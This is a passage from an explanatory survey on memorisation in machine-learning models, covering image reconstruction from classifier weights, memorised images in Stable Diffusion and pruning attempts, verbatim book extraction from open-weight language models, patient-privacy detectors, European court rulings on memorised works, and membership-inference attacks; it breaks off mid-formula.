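Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou (2023), in *Revealing Model Biases*, tried to use reconstruction to detect bias, meaning reliance on an irrelevant feature. They reasoned that if a network has learned to recognise animals, the animals should appear clearly in images recovered from its weights, and that they should be harder to recover if the network relies on a mark in the corner instead. Their score is the average SSIM of the ten best reconstructions.

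The test used CIFAR-10 photographs with small squares added, black for vehicles and white for animals. In the easiest version, the square was always in the top left corner. In harder versions, it appeared in one of three or five positions chosen for each class. Each network trained on only 100 images.

The network with the fixed square produced the worst reconstructions and had the lowest accuracy on unmarked test images, as the researchers expected. But both networks with movable squares scored higher than the network without squares, and were also more accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection, the results were:

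| Training images | Accuracy on unmarked images | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | 69.2% | 0.680 |
| Square in a fixed corner | 65.0% | 0.635 |
| Square in one of five positions per class | 68.2% | 0.698 |

The network trained with movable squares got the best similarity score, although it was slightly less accurate than the one trained without squares. Mehmanchi and colleagues suggest that squares are easy to reconstruct and so raise the score. If so, the feature that the method should expose can make a network look better. It is also unclear how much this network relied on the squares. The researchers could have measured this by adding a square to test images and counting how many answers changed, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags.

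The score can't be used to compare networks trained on different kinds of images either. A digit classifier with 89.8% accuracy scored 0.186, while a photograph classifier with 77.1% accuracy scored 0.518. Mehmanchi and colleagues point out that the digits were reconstructed well but their backgrounds were not, and that SSIM is therefore unsuitable for this dataset. The later theorem on non-uniqueness offers an explanation. The weights hold no information about background pixels that never vary, so the search can give those pixels almost any value. The low score then comes from this missing information and not from bias.

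Merging creates a similar difficulty for the square in the fixed corner. An average of several marked photographs would show a sharp square and a blurred animal, because the square is always in the same place while the animals vary. Such a reconstruction could appear even if the network used the animals as well as the square. A clear animal could be due in large part to the starting point or to the researchers' use of the training images to select the best matches.

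Recovered images may still suggest what to test. If squares kept appearing in reconstructions from different starting points, an auditor would have a good reason to test the network on photographs with added squares, even without knowing whether any reconstructed photograph was real.

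## Memorised images in image generators and the attempt to locate them

An image generator may reproduce a training image when given the right prompt, whereas getting one out of a classifier means computing it from the weights. Researchers know of 500 captions that make Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022, reproduce all or part of a training image. In 2024, two teams reported that they could find and delete the parts of the model responsible for these copies. A 2026 study recovered most of the images from the edited models.

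### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, a program mixes a training image with random noise, ε, and adjusts the network to predict the noise from the mixture. The network also receives the caption's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. If xₜ is the mixture at noise level t, y the embedding and ε̂ the network's prediction, training reduces

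‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²

To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it, often over about 50 steps. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures for the same prompt. If the model has memorised a caption's training image verbatim, almost any starting noise leads to that image. In a weaker form, called template memorisation, the model reproduces only part of the image. For example, it may reproduce a phone case but vary the pattern on it.

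### When a similar picture counts as a copy

Researchers usually measure copying with SSCD, a network built to detect copied images. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures how similar the images are. A score above 0.7 usually counts as a copy.

That number means different things for different kinds of image, because two pictures of similar things can score highly even if neither is a copy. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 0.85 for synthetic pictures of human embryos, which all look much alike.

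In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) argue that an auditor first has to know how high the scores go for images the model has not memorised. If k of N such control images score at least as high as the suspect image, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). For example, if four of 999 controls score that high, the p-value is 0.005.

The controls are easy to get wrong. Majhi and Bagchi tried comparing each image's score with the scores of random images, and this wrongly identified 596 of 2,365 unmemorised images as copies. A picture generated from the caption "red bicycle against a wall" will resemble the photograph with that caption more than it resembles a random photograph, even if the model copied nothing. The controls therefore need their own captions and generated pictures.

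With such controls, the test confirmed 36 of 61 supposedly memorised images from an existing benchmark, at an expected false discovery rate of 5%. It confirmed 46 when Majhi and Bagchi scored each image by its most similar generated picture instead of a typical one. An auditor therefore also has to decide whether an image that is copied only occasionally counts as memorised.

### A few neurons per image

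Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for memorised images in the layers where the caption's embedding enters Stable Diffusion's image network. Their method, NeMo, has two stages:

1. Record each neuron's activation on captions the model has not memorised, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a memorised caption with activation a, compute z = (a − μ)/σ. Switch off the neurons with z beyond 5 in either direction, then lower this limit until the copying stops. (The search also adds the most active neurons in each layer if necessary.)
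2. Switch the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and drop those whose return doesn't restore the copying.

NeMo tests whether copying has stopped by comparing the first denoising step across different starting noise. If the similarity is no higher than a threshold set on 50,000 other captions, the image counts as no longer memorised.

For verbatim copies, NeMo found a median of four neurons, and for 28 captions it found only one. Switching the neurons off reduced the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80, so the choice of neurons mattered.

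In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues examined different layers and concluded that memorised images share a small set of weights. They adapted Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations it receives. They then deleted the weights that scored in the top 1% for memorised captions and scored higher for those captions than for an empty prompt.

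The sets of weights found with different groups of ten captions overlapped heavily. Deleting the set found with one group also reduced copying for captions outside that group. In another test, Chavhan and colleagues trained a model further on a collection in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An extraction attack recovered eight of these images before pruning and none afterwards.

Both teams tested their pruned models with captions. If a caption no longer produces its memorised image, the pruning may have removed the image from the model or only stopped that caption from retrieving it. Hintersdorf and colleagues had noted that the neurons they identified trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

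### Recovering the images

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all five developers of NeMo, tested whether pruning had removed the images from the model. They kept the pruned model fixed and searched for a different input embedding that would produce the known image, gradually adjusting the embedding's numbers to bring the output closer to that image. The resulting embeddings don't correspond to meaningful text, and finding them requires full access to the model and a copy of the image.

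The main test covered the 112 images that the model had memorised verbatim. Kowalczuk and colleagues counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten generated pictures had a similarity to it above 0.7.

| Images and model | Share reproduced from the caption | Share reproduced after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, original model | 0.98 | – |
| Memorised, after NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Memorised, after Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
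| Not memorised, original model | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 |

The results are less dramatic for the other 388 captions, which lead to template copies. On the same measure, the search raised the share reproduced from 0.06 to 0.24 after NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.16 after Wanda. Whole-picture similarity is a poor measure for these images because the model copies only part of each one.

### Finding an image or forcing it

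A search that is given its target might create the image instead of finding it in the model. An embedding has 59,136 numbers, while the model's compressed version of a picture has only 16,384, so an embedding can probably specify almost any picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this by running the search for 1,000 steps on 100 ordinary photographs that the model had not memorised, and the search reproduced all of them.

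A successful search is therefore meaningful only if it is much faster than it would be for other images. Verbatim memorised images needed about ten steps, while ordinary photographs needed about 500. As a harder comparison, the researchers used pictures that the model had generated from ordinary captions, and these still needed up to 200 steps. They therefore stopped every search in the main test after 50 steps. Many memorised images needed fewer. After NeMo, a single step recovered 73% of them, and after Wanda, 25 steps recovered 49%.

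The limit on steps matters a great deal, because the search reproduced 2% of unmemorised images at 50 steps, 8% at 100 and 25% at 150. At 50 steps, the contrast between 72% or 99% and 2% is strong evidence that the pruned models still held most of the memorised images. It is weaker evidence about any single image, because the search occasionally succeeds on an unmemorised one.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for memorised images in pruned models but ran the control on the original model. Repeating the control on the pruned models would show whether pruning had made it easier to force the models to produce any image, memorised or not. Memorised images may also be easier targets because some are podcast covers with simple layouts.

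A later experiment partly answers the second concern. The researchers retrained the whole model to produce similar but different pictures in place of the memorised ones, and the same search recovered only 2% of the memorised images. If those images were just easy to force from the model, the search should have kept succeeding. However, the retraining used embeddings found by this search, so the model may also have become resistant to the search itself.

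### Evidence against a single location

Kowalczuk and colleagues present three lines of evidence that memorised images don't sit in one small part of the model. They searched for the same image from 100 random embeddings, and every search succeeded. The final embeddings were further apart than the starting ones. This shows that inputs far from the original caption can also produce the image, but it is weak evidence about the weights, since very different inputs could still depend on the same few weights.

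They then compared the activations that these 100 embeddings produced. Although all the embeddings led to the same picture, their activations differed about as much as those for the captions of 100 different memorised images. In the layers that Wanda prunes, the differences were slightly smaller but still substantial.

The remaining evidence is a comparison of the weights that each pruning method selected for different embeddings. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of weights selected for both embeddings by the number selected for either. With Wanda, this overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the high values are misleading because NeMo often selected nothing in the later layers, and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement.

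For both methods, the overlap between embeddings for one image was about the same as the overlap between captions for different images. This counts against the idea that each image has its own neurons, but less against Chavhan and colleagues' claim, because if all memorised images depended on one shared set of weights, two inputs for the same image would be expected to agree no more than inputs for different images. The stronger evidence against a shared set is that the search still recovered 72% of the images after Wanda had deleted that set. Deleting 10% of the weights instead of 1% removed the images but also badly damaged the model's ability to generate other pictures.

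The images could still be stored in a small set of weights, because the study examined only the layers where NeMo and Wanda operate and relied on their methods for choosing weights. But anyone who wants to delete an image needs a better way to find it in the weights. Retraining every weight was more effective and didn't lower the standard image-quality score, while training only a small add-on to the model failed.

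### An old model and newer claims

Kowalczuk and colleagues studied a 2022 model because it is the only one with a comprehensive public list of memorised captions. Developers of newer models select their training data more carefully and remove duplicates, which reduces memorisation. The results therefore show how hard it is to remove memorised images from a model, but not how many images current generators memorise.

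The researchers repeated the test on a small set of memorised images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. The search raised the share of these images reproduced from 0.06 to 1.00 after NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.53 after Wanda. Hintersdorf and colleagues had checked version 2 in 2024 and found no clearly memorised captions.

Researchers continue to propose specific locations for memorised images. Lian, Cai and colleagues traced copying to a few attention heads, the components that link words in the prompt to parts of the picture (*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, November 2026). Suppressing the relevant signal in three heads in each of the first four layers with such heads lowered the average similarity to the training images from 0.51 to 0.16 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The pictures also matched their prompts somewhat less well. The researchers tested with the known captions, so the result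 doesn't show whether an image was removed or only hidden. The method is also applied only during generation, so anyone with the weights could leave it out.

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, instead traced the trigger to the prompt's embedding. They found that the words of a memorised caption contribute little to the copying, and that most of the effect comes from the end-of-text marker and the padding after it, which repeats that marker. This could explain why small changes to the input stop the copying, but it doesn't show where the model stores the image.

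### Copies of patients

Hospitals could protect patients by sharing synthetic scans instead of real ones, but not if the generator copies its training data. Copying is more likely when the training set is small. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on different numbers of everyday photographs, keeping the number of training steps the same, and generated 500 pictures from each model. When the model was trained on 100 photographs, 483 of the 500 pictures were copies. There were 103 copies with 500 training photographs, and between two and six with 1,000.

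*Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dar and others that tested generators on several kinds of medical images. The generators had memorised more than 37% of patient records, and nearly 70% of the samples they generated were copies of patients' images. A copied brain scan can identify a patient even without a name, because the folds of the brain differ from person to person.

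General-purpose copy detectors work poorly on such scans, which all show the same anatomy. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, used a network pretrained on MRI scans and compared images at three of its layers. For each new image, they find the highest similarity to any training image in each layer and combine the three values into a score s. To learn what similarity is normal, they repeatedly draw two random halves of the training set and compare them. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from these comparisons, the index is

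MI = (s − μ)/σ

If the normal similarity is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, an image with a score of 0.84 has an index of 3.

Deo and colleagues tested the index on brain, knee and spine scans, replacing between 5% and 45% of the test images with training images. The index separated copies from other images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, even when the copies had added noise or altered brightness. The AUROC fell to 0.87 for copies rotated by three degrees, 0.76 for copies rotated by five degrees, and about 0.73 for mirrored copies. Standard measures of image quality improved as the share of copies rose, so a developer who relied on them might choose the generator that copies most.

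This test used planted copies and no generated images, so it doesn't show how well the index detects the imperfect copies generators make. The index also seems miscalibrated. On a rescaled version, −1 means a copy, 0 normal similarity and 1 a novel image. Images that weren't copies should average about 0, but they averaged 0.7. This may be because the two random halves shared some images, which would make the normal similarity look too high.

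Scardace and colleagues tested their detector, DeepSSIM++, on scans generated by a diffusion model they had trained to memorise 2,195 brain scans. To make it memorise them, they duplicated images, trained for longer and gave each scan a unique caption. The detector learns to predict how similar two scans would be if perfectly aligned, even when one of them is rotated, mirrored or noisy. Three experts sorted 8,780 pairs of real and generated scans into exact duplicates, near-duplicates and unrelated pairs, and agreed almost perfectly.

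The table shows the share of exact duplicates that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs.

| Method | Aligned scans | Rotated, mirrored or altered scans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSSIM++ | 94% | 91% |
| Method based on SSCD | 54% | 28% |

Only about 4.4% of the pairs were exact duplicates, so on the aligned scans the detector would correctly flag about 363 pairs and wrongly flag about 420. Many of the wrongly flagged pairs are probably near-duplicates, which could also expose a patient. At the stricter threshold that Scardace and colleagues chose, about 75% of the flagged pairs were exact duplicates, but the detector flagged only 69% of the exact duplicates, and 58% on the altered scans.

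The two teams disagree about whether one threshold can work for every dataset. Deo and colleagues suggest that it might, since their index varied little across three MRI collections. Scardace and colleagues expect to need new thresholds for each dataset. Their results support caution, because SSCD with its published thresholds labelled almost every pair an exact duplicate, including unrelated pairs.

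Scardace and colleagues also compared the generated scans only with training scans, although they had set aside 388 real scans that the generator didn't train on directly. Comparing the generated scans with these as well would show how often near-duplicates arise by chance.

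## Books and personal details that language models can recite

An investigator can compute the exact probability that a language model will reproduce a passage word for word, whereas checking an image generator for copying requires deciding how similar two pictures must be to count as a copy. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a 2025 study by A. Feder Cooper and others, computed these probabilities for passages from 200 books, using 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

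### The probability of reciting a passage

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws one. To measure memorisation, the investigator takes 100 tokens from a book and gives the model the first 50. The investigator then looks up the probability that the model assigns to each of the next 50 tokens of the real text, given everything before it. The product is the extraction probability:

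p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token has a probability of 0.99, p is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the model will recite the passage in most attempts. At 0.9 per token, p is only about 0.00515, or one attempt in 194. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get the passage at least once with probability q, a user therefore needs

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

attempts, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out. For a 90% chance, that means three attempts in the first example and 446 in the second.

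The measure comes from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). The older test makes the model choose its most probable token at every step and checks only whether the result matches the book exactly. It would count the passage with a probability of 0.9 per token as a full success, although a user of a model that draws its tokens at random would rarely see that passage. Computing p also takes just one run of the model, because the investigator already has the true text and doesn't need the model to generate it.

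### Two hundred books

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers computed p for a passage starting every ten characters through each book. *The Great Gatsby* had about 27,000 of these overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, equivalent to about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted passage.

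The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of Books3.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
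| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, was the main exception. It had memorised almost all of a few books, including Harry Potter and George Orwell's *1984*. When given the opening words of Harry Potter, it wrote out nearly the entire novel, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical.

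An average rate hides whole-book memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and a developer could cite that figure as proof that memorisation is rare. The 200 books don't show how common whole-book memorisation is either. The researchers drew 100 titles at random and picked the rest by hand, partly for their popularity, so heavily memorised books are probably over-represented.

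Low coverage is also weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a book. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800. However, some passages from other books couldn't be extracted at any context length tested.

How much a model memorises depends on training choices as well as size. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting protected text, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long passages of in-copyright books from four of them, though most of their trials yielded little.

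### Completing a text that was never in the training data

A model can recite a passage from a book without having trained on that book, because the passage may also appear elsewhere. The 2025 book study tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Four short passages still counted as extracted. They were quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, that Phi 4 had very likely memorised from other sources.

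In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

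Most of these passages were still in the data in another form, either as near-duplicates, such as the same text with a word changed, or as shorter pieces. Others were predictable, like a sequence of numbers. When the researchers also deleted text that shared shorter strings with a passage, the share of passages that the models completed fell to about 1%.

Liu and colleagues also taught existing models to complete a target text by training them further on data built to share no string of a chosen length with it. Anyone who builds such data has to know the target in advance, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. But a developer could truthfully report finding no copy of a text in its data even though its model recites that text.

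Cooper and colleagues don't think these results are a reason to distrust extraction. They count a near-duplicate as training data because the model has seen the content. The two teams disagree less than it appears, since both accept that a long, unpredictable passage must have reached the model somehow. But Liu and colleagues show that such a passage doesn't identify the document it came from, which matters to a publisher trying to prove that a developer copied a particular file.

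### Memorisation or good prediction

Short matches can overstate how much a model has memorized. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, about a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions were just predictable prose. With 50-token continuations, the same model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the comparison passages. The 0.04% was a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

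Prompts that an investigator has optimised need the same comparison. Cooper and colleagues tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. They used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

For whole books, the researchers paired each title in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a book the same author published after training ended. They used the highest probability the model gave to any passage of the newer book as the threshold for the older one. Because the newer books contained some old text (the recent Hunger Games novel quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven"), the researchers first removed the quotations they could trace to earlier sources.

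The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At these thresholds, the model had memorised 31.3% of Coates's essays, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. A threshold based on one newer book may be too low, since another might contain a more predictable sentence. However, raising the threshold 100,000-fold only lowered the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* to 55.6%, so most of that result doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

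Much of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that beats the comparison book and would appear within a realistic number of attempts.

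Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs no unseen text. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder. They therefore divide the probability of the continuation s after its real opening by its average probability after other openings from the training data:

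ratio = P(s | real opening) / average P(s | other openings)

Suppose a model gives a continuation a probability of 0.5 after one opening. If the continuation's average probability across openings is 0.25, the ratio is 2 and the continuation is just common. If the average is one in a million, the ratio is 500,000 and the continuation is specific to that opening. In the training data of the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorised failed this test.

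That range is an upper limit on how much earlier studies exaggerated, because the test detects only a link between one opening and one continuation. A software licence that appears in thousands of files can follow many different openings, so the test could classify it as common even if the model can recite every word. To check the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time, and measured how much the omission lowered that sequence's probability. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is encouraging but far too low to treat them as interchangeable.

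### What a model can recite and what it does recite

All these tests begin by giving the model text from the document being tested, which few users do. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared this with more ordinary use. They studied three models with fully public training data, the largest being OLMo 3 32B. They prompted the models with the openings of training documents, ordinary sentences absent from the data, one common word, or nothing, then searched the training data for every string the models generated.

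Prompting with ordinary sentences drew out far less training text than prompting with the opening of a training document. The longest copied string averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32. Outputs of at least 50 tokens that matched a training document in full made up no more than 0.03% of the total, compared with 0.14% to 0.52%. At a rate of 0.03%, a service that generated a million texts a day would still produce 300 such copies.

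With no prompt, the models reproduced as much training text as after document openings, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and data. On a measure of near-verbatim copying, OLMo 3 scored 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 with document openings. Barmina and colleagues express the comparison as the share of the combined score that comes from the non-adversarial setting:

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.009) ≈ 0.74

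A value above 0.5 means that a test using only document openings would have underestimated the copying. Most of the copied text was harmless licences, computer code and templates that occur many times in the data. The prompts weren't a sample of real users' questions, so the study doesn't show how often chatbots give people copied text.

### Records that appear once

The books that Llama recites are mostly famous ones. The researchers had suspected that popular titles would be memorised more because other websites repeat their text, so the model trains on the same words many times. A patient's record might appear only once. A model's recitation of Harry Potter is therefore weak evidence of whether it will recite that record, and so is an average memorisation rate over a training set full of duplicates.

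A single copy of a text in the training data can be enough for a model to recite it. Tiwari and colleagues also tested a benchmark of sequences that each occur only once. About 40% were common text by their measure, so commonness doesn't explain why the rest can be recited. The risk of recitation rises when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own small collection, because training usually passes over the same records several times.

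Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measured what fine-tuned models retain about individuals. They used three collections:

- student essays in which annotators had marked names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and other personal details
- invented files on job applicants, from which the model learned to extract contact details
- published medical cases, to each of which the researchers attached an invented patient number

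After training a model on medical cases, researchers gave it only a patient's number and checked how much probability it assigned to the right diagnosis. The number has no medical meaning, so the model can link it to the diagnosis only if it has memorised that patient's case.

To separate memorisation from skill, they split each collection in half and trained one model on each half. For a token that belongs to a record in the first half, the score is

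log P(token, first model) − log P(token, second model)

Both models learn how addresses look and which diseases are common, so this knowledge cancels out in the score. If the first model gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.02, the score is log 10, or about 2.3.

Memorisation kept growing long after the models had stopped improving on new records, and levelled off only at around ten times the best stopping point. It was greater with smaller collections, larger training steps and harder tasks. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the best point, whereas in the book results larger models generally memorised more.

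Stopping training early removed much of the memorisation but helped least with rare details. In one experiment, between 1% and 10% of the applicant files included a question about a favourite number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could answer correctly only by memorising it. Developers choose the stopping point by the average error over all records, which depends mostly on the easy majority. By the time that average stops improving, the model may already have memorised the few rare answers.

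These scores are closer to membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data. They don't give the chance that a user will see someone's diagnosis. If training raises the probability of a phone number from one in a billion to one in a million, the model has clearly retained something, but it will almost never print the number. Estimating exposure would also require the probability of extracting each detail. For fine-tuned models, that probability should be measured with prompts that staff or customers might write.

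Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also turned the score into a training penalty on any token that the first model predicts much better than the second. The penalty reduced memorisation to nearly the level of a model that had not trained on the records, with little loss of performance. The method requires no list of sensitive details, but the organisation has to train a second model and can train the main one on only half of its data.

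### Personal facts that a model works out

A model can reveal a fact about someone without having stored it. If a user writes only that a colleague complains about the hook turns on her drive to work, a model may correctly guess that she lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The model can do this without any record of her in its training data, so a search of its weights would not find one.

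Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, list five ways in which language models expose personal data: reciting training data, leaks of users' conversations, leaks by software agents with access to private documents, inference of the kind just described, and collecting scattered public facts. In one of their examples, a research tool built on ChatGPT found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, and pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

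A review of 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 found that about 92% concerned either the memorisation of training data or the protection of conversations. Less than 8% concerned the other three privacy risks it considered. These figures show where researchers have worked, but not which of the five risks harms people most, because the review has no comparable count of incidents.

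Correct guesses also make it harder to tell which details a model has memorised. If a model gives the right home town for 30 of 100 people in its training data, it may have guessed some of them from surnames. An investigator should ask the same question about 100 similar people who are not in the data. If the model is right about 25 of them, only about five of the 30 correct answers point to memorisation. Random patient numbers avoid most of this problem because they give no clue to a diagnosis, though a model could still be right by naming a common disease.

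### What courts have made of it

Two European courts ruled on memorisation within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, according to AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025). The regional court held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both by memorising them in the model and by delivering them to users. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that German law allows copying to assemble data for text and data mining, but that the court did not extend this exception to training the model itself.

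The court reasoned that the matches were too long and complex to be coincidence, so the model had to contain the lyrics. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court considered it enough that someone could retrieve them with some probability using suitable tools. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

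In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. This left a claim of secondary infringement. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) summarises the issue as whether Stability AI had imported and distributed an infringing article by making the model available in the country.

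The High Court accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, like a file of weights. But it held that an article is an infringing copy only if it is or contains a copy, and that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's works, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. Getty had argued that a model could be an infringing copy even if no copy remained inside it, because making the model had involved copying. A judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

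The Munich and London rulings conflict less on the facts than their outcomes suggest. The Munich case involved lyrics that users could retrieve, while the London court found no stored copy of the works at issue. Researchers have extracted a few hundred other memorised images from early versions of Stable Diffusion, but this doesn't show whether a particular Getty photograph was memorised.

The same Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court heard research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. The comparison fits Llama 3.1 70B quite well for Harry Potter but badly for *Sandman Slim*, because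 the model has kept less than 1% of that novel, too little for any decoder to recover it.

If a model contains any text that can be retrieved "with some probability", a court must also decide how much probability is enough. By Cooper and colleagues' figures, Llama contains two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* if text that nobody could extract in practice counts, and an eighth if it doesn't. The 2025 book study argues that copyright law might treat even inaccessible text as a copy inside the model, but that the difficulty of extraction should affect who is liable for the output. A user who needs thousands of attempts to obtain a passage may bear more of the responsibility.

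According to the same study, the class actions that American authors have brought are likely to run into trouble. All members of a class must share the same basic legal and factual questions, but whether a model contains a substantial part of a book depends on the model and the book, and can differ even between two books by the same author. Each claimant might therefore need a separate measurement.

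## Checking models trained on confidential records before release

Many health records are kept in secure research environments, computer systems where approved researchers can analyse confidential data but can't take it away. If a researcher trains a model there and wants to publish it, the environment's staff must first decide whether releasing the model would also release patients' data. The courts in Munich and London, by contrast, had to judge models already in use. The staff have an advantage over publishers and artists because they hold the training records and can usually retrain the model.

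*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) describes membership inference, which judges whether a particular record was in the training data, as one of the standard checks. Extracting a record that nobody could have guessed also shows that it was in the training data, so a model that withstood every possible membership attack would be safe from this kind of extraction too. Reconstructing the training data would be a poor test before release, since many different datasets can fit the same weights.

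### The likelihood-ratio attack

*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) describes the problem as a game with two possible worlds. The training data in the two worlds differ only in whether they include a certain person's record. The attacker examines a model and guesses which world it came from. A link between smoking and lung cancer would show up in both worlds, so learning it from the model doesn't violate anyone's privacy.

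A low error on a record is weak evidence of membership by itself, because a model will make little error on a textbook case of pneumonia whether or not it trained on that patient. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and others introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), corrects for how difficult each record is:

1. Train many comparison models of the same kind on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
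2. Take the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to a score, φ = log(p/(1 − p)). This carries the same information as the model's loss on the record, but the scores follow a bell curve more closely.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models trained with the record, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and another to the scores of the models trained without it, with μ₀ and σ₀.
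4. Compute φ for the model under test and compare how likely it is under the two distributions:

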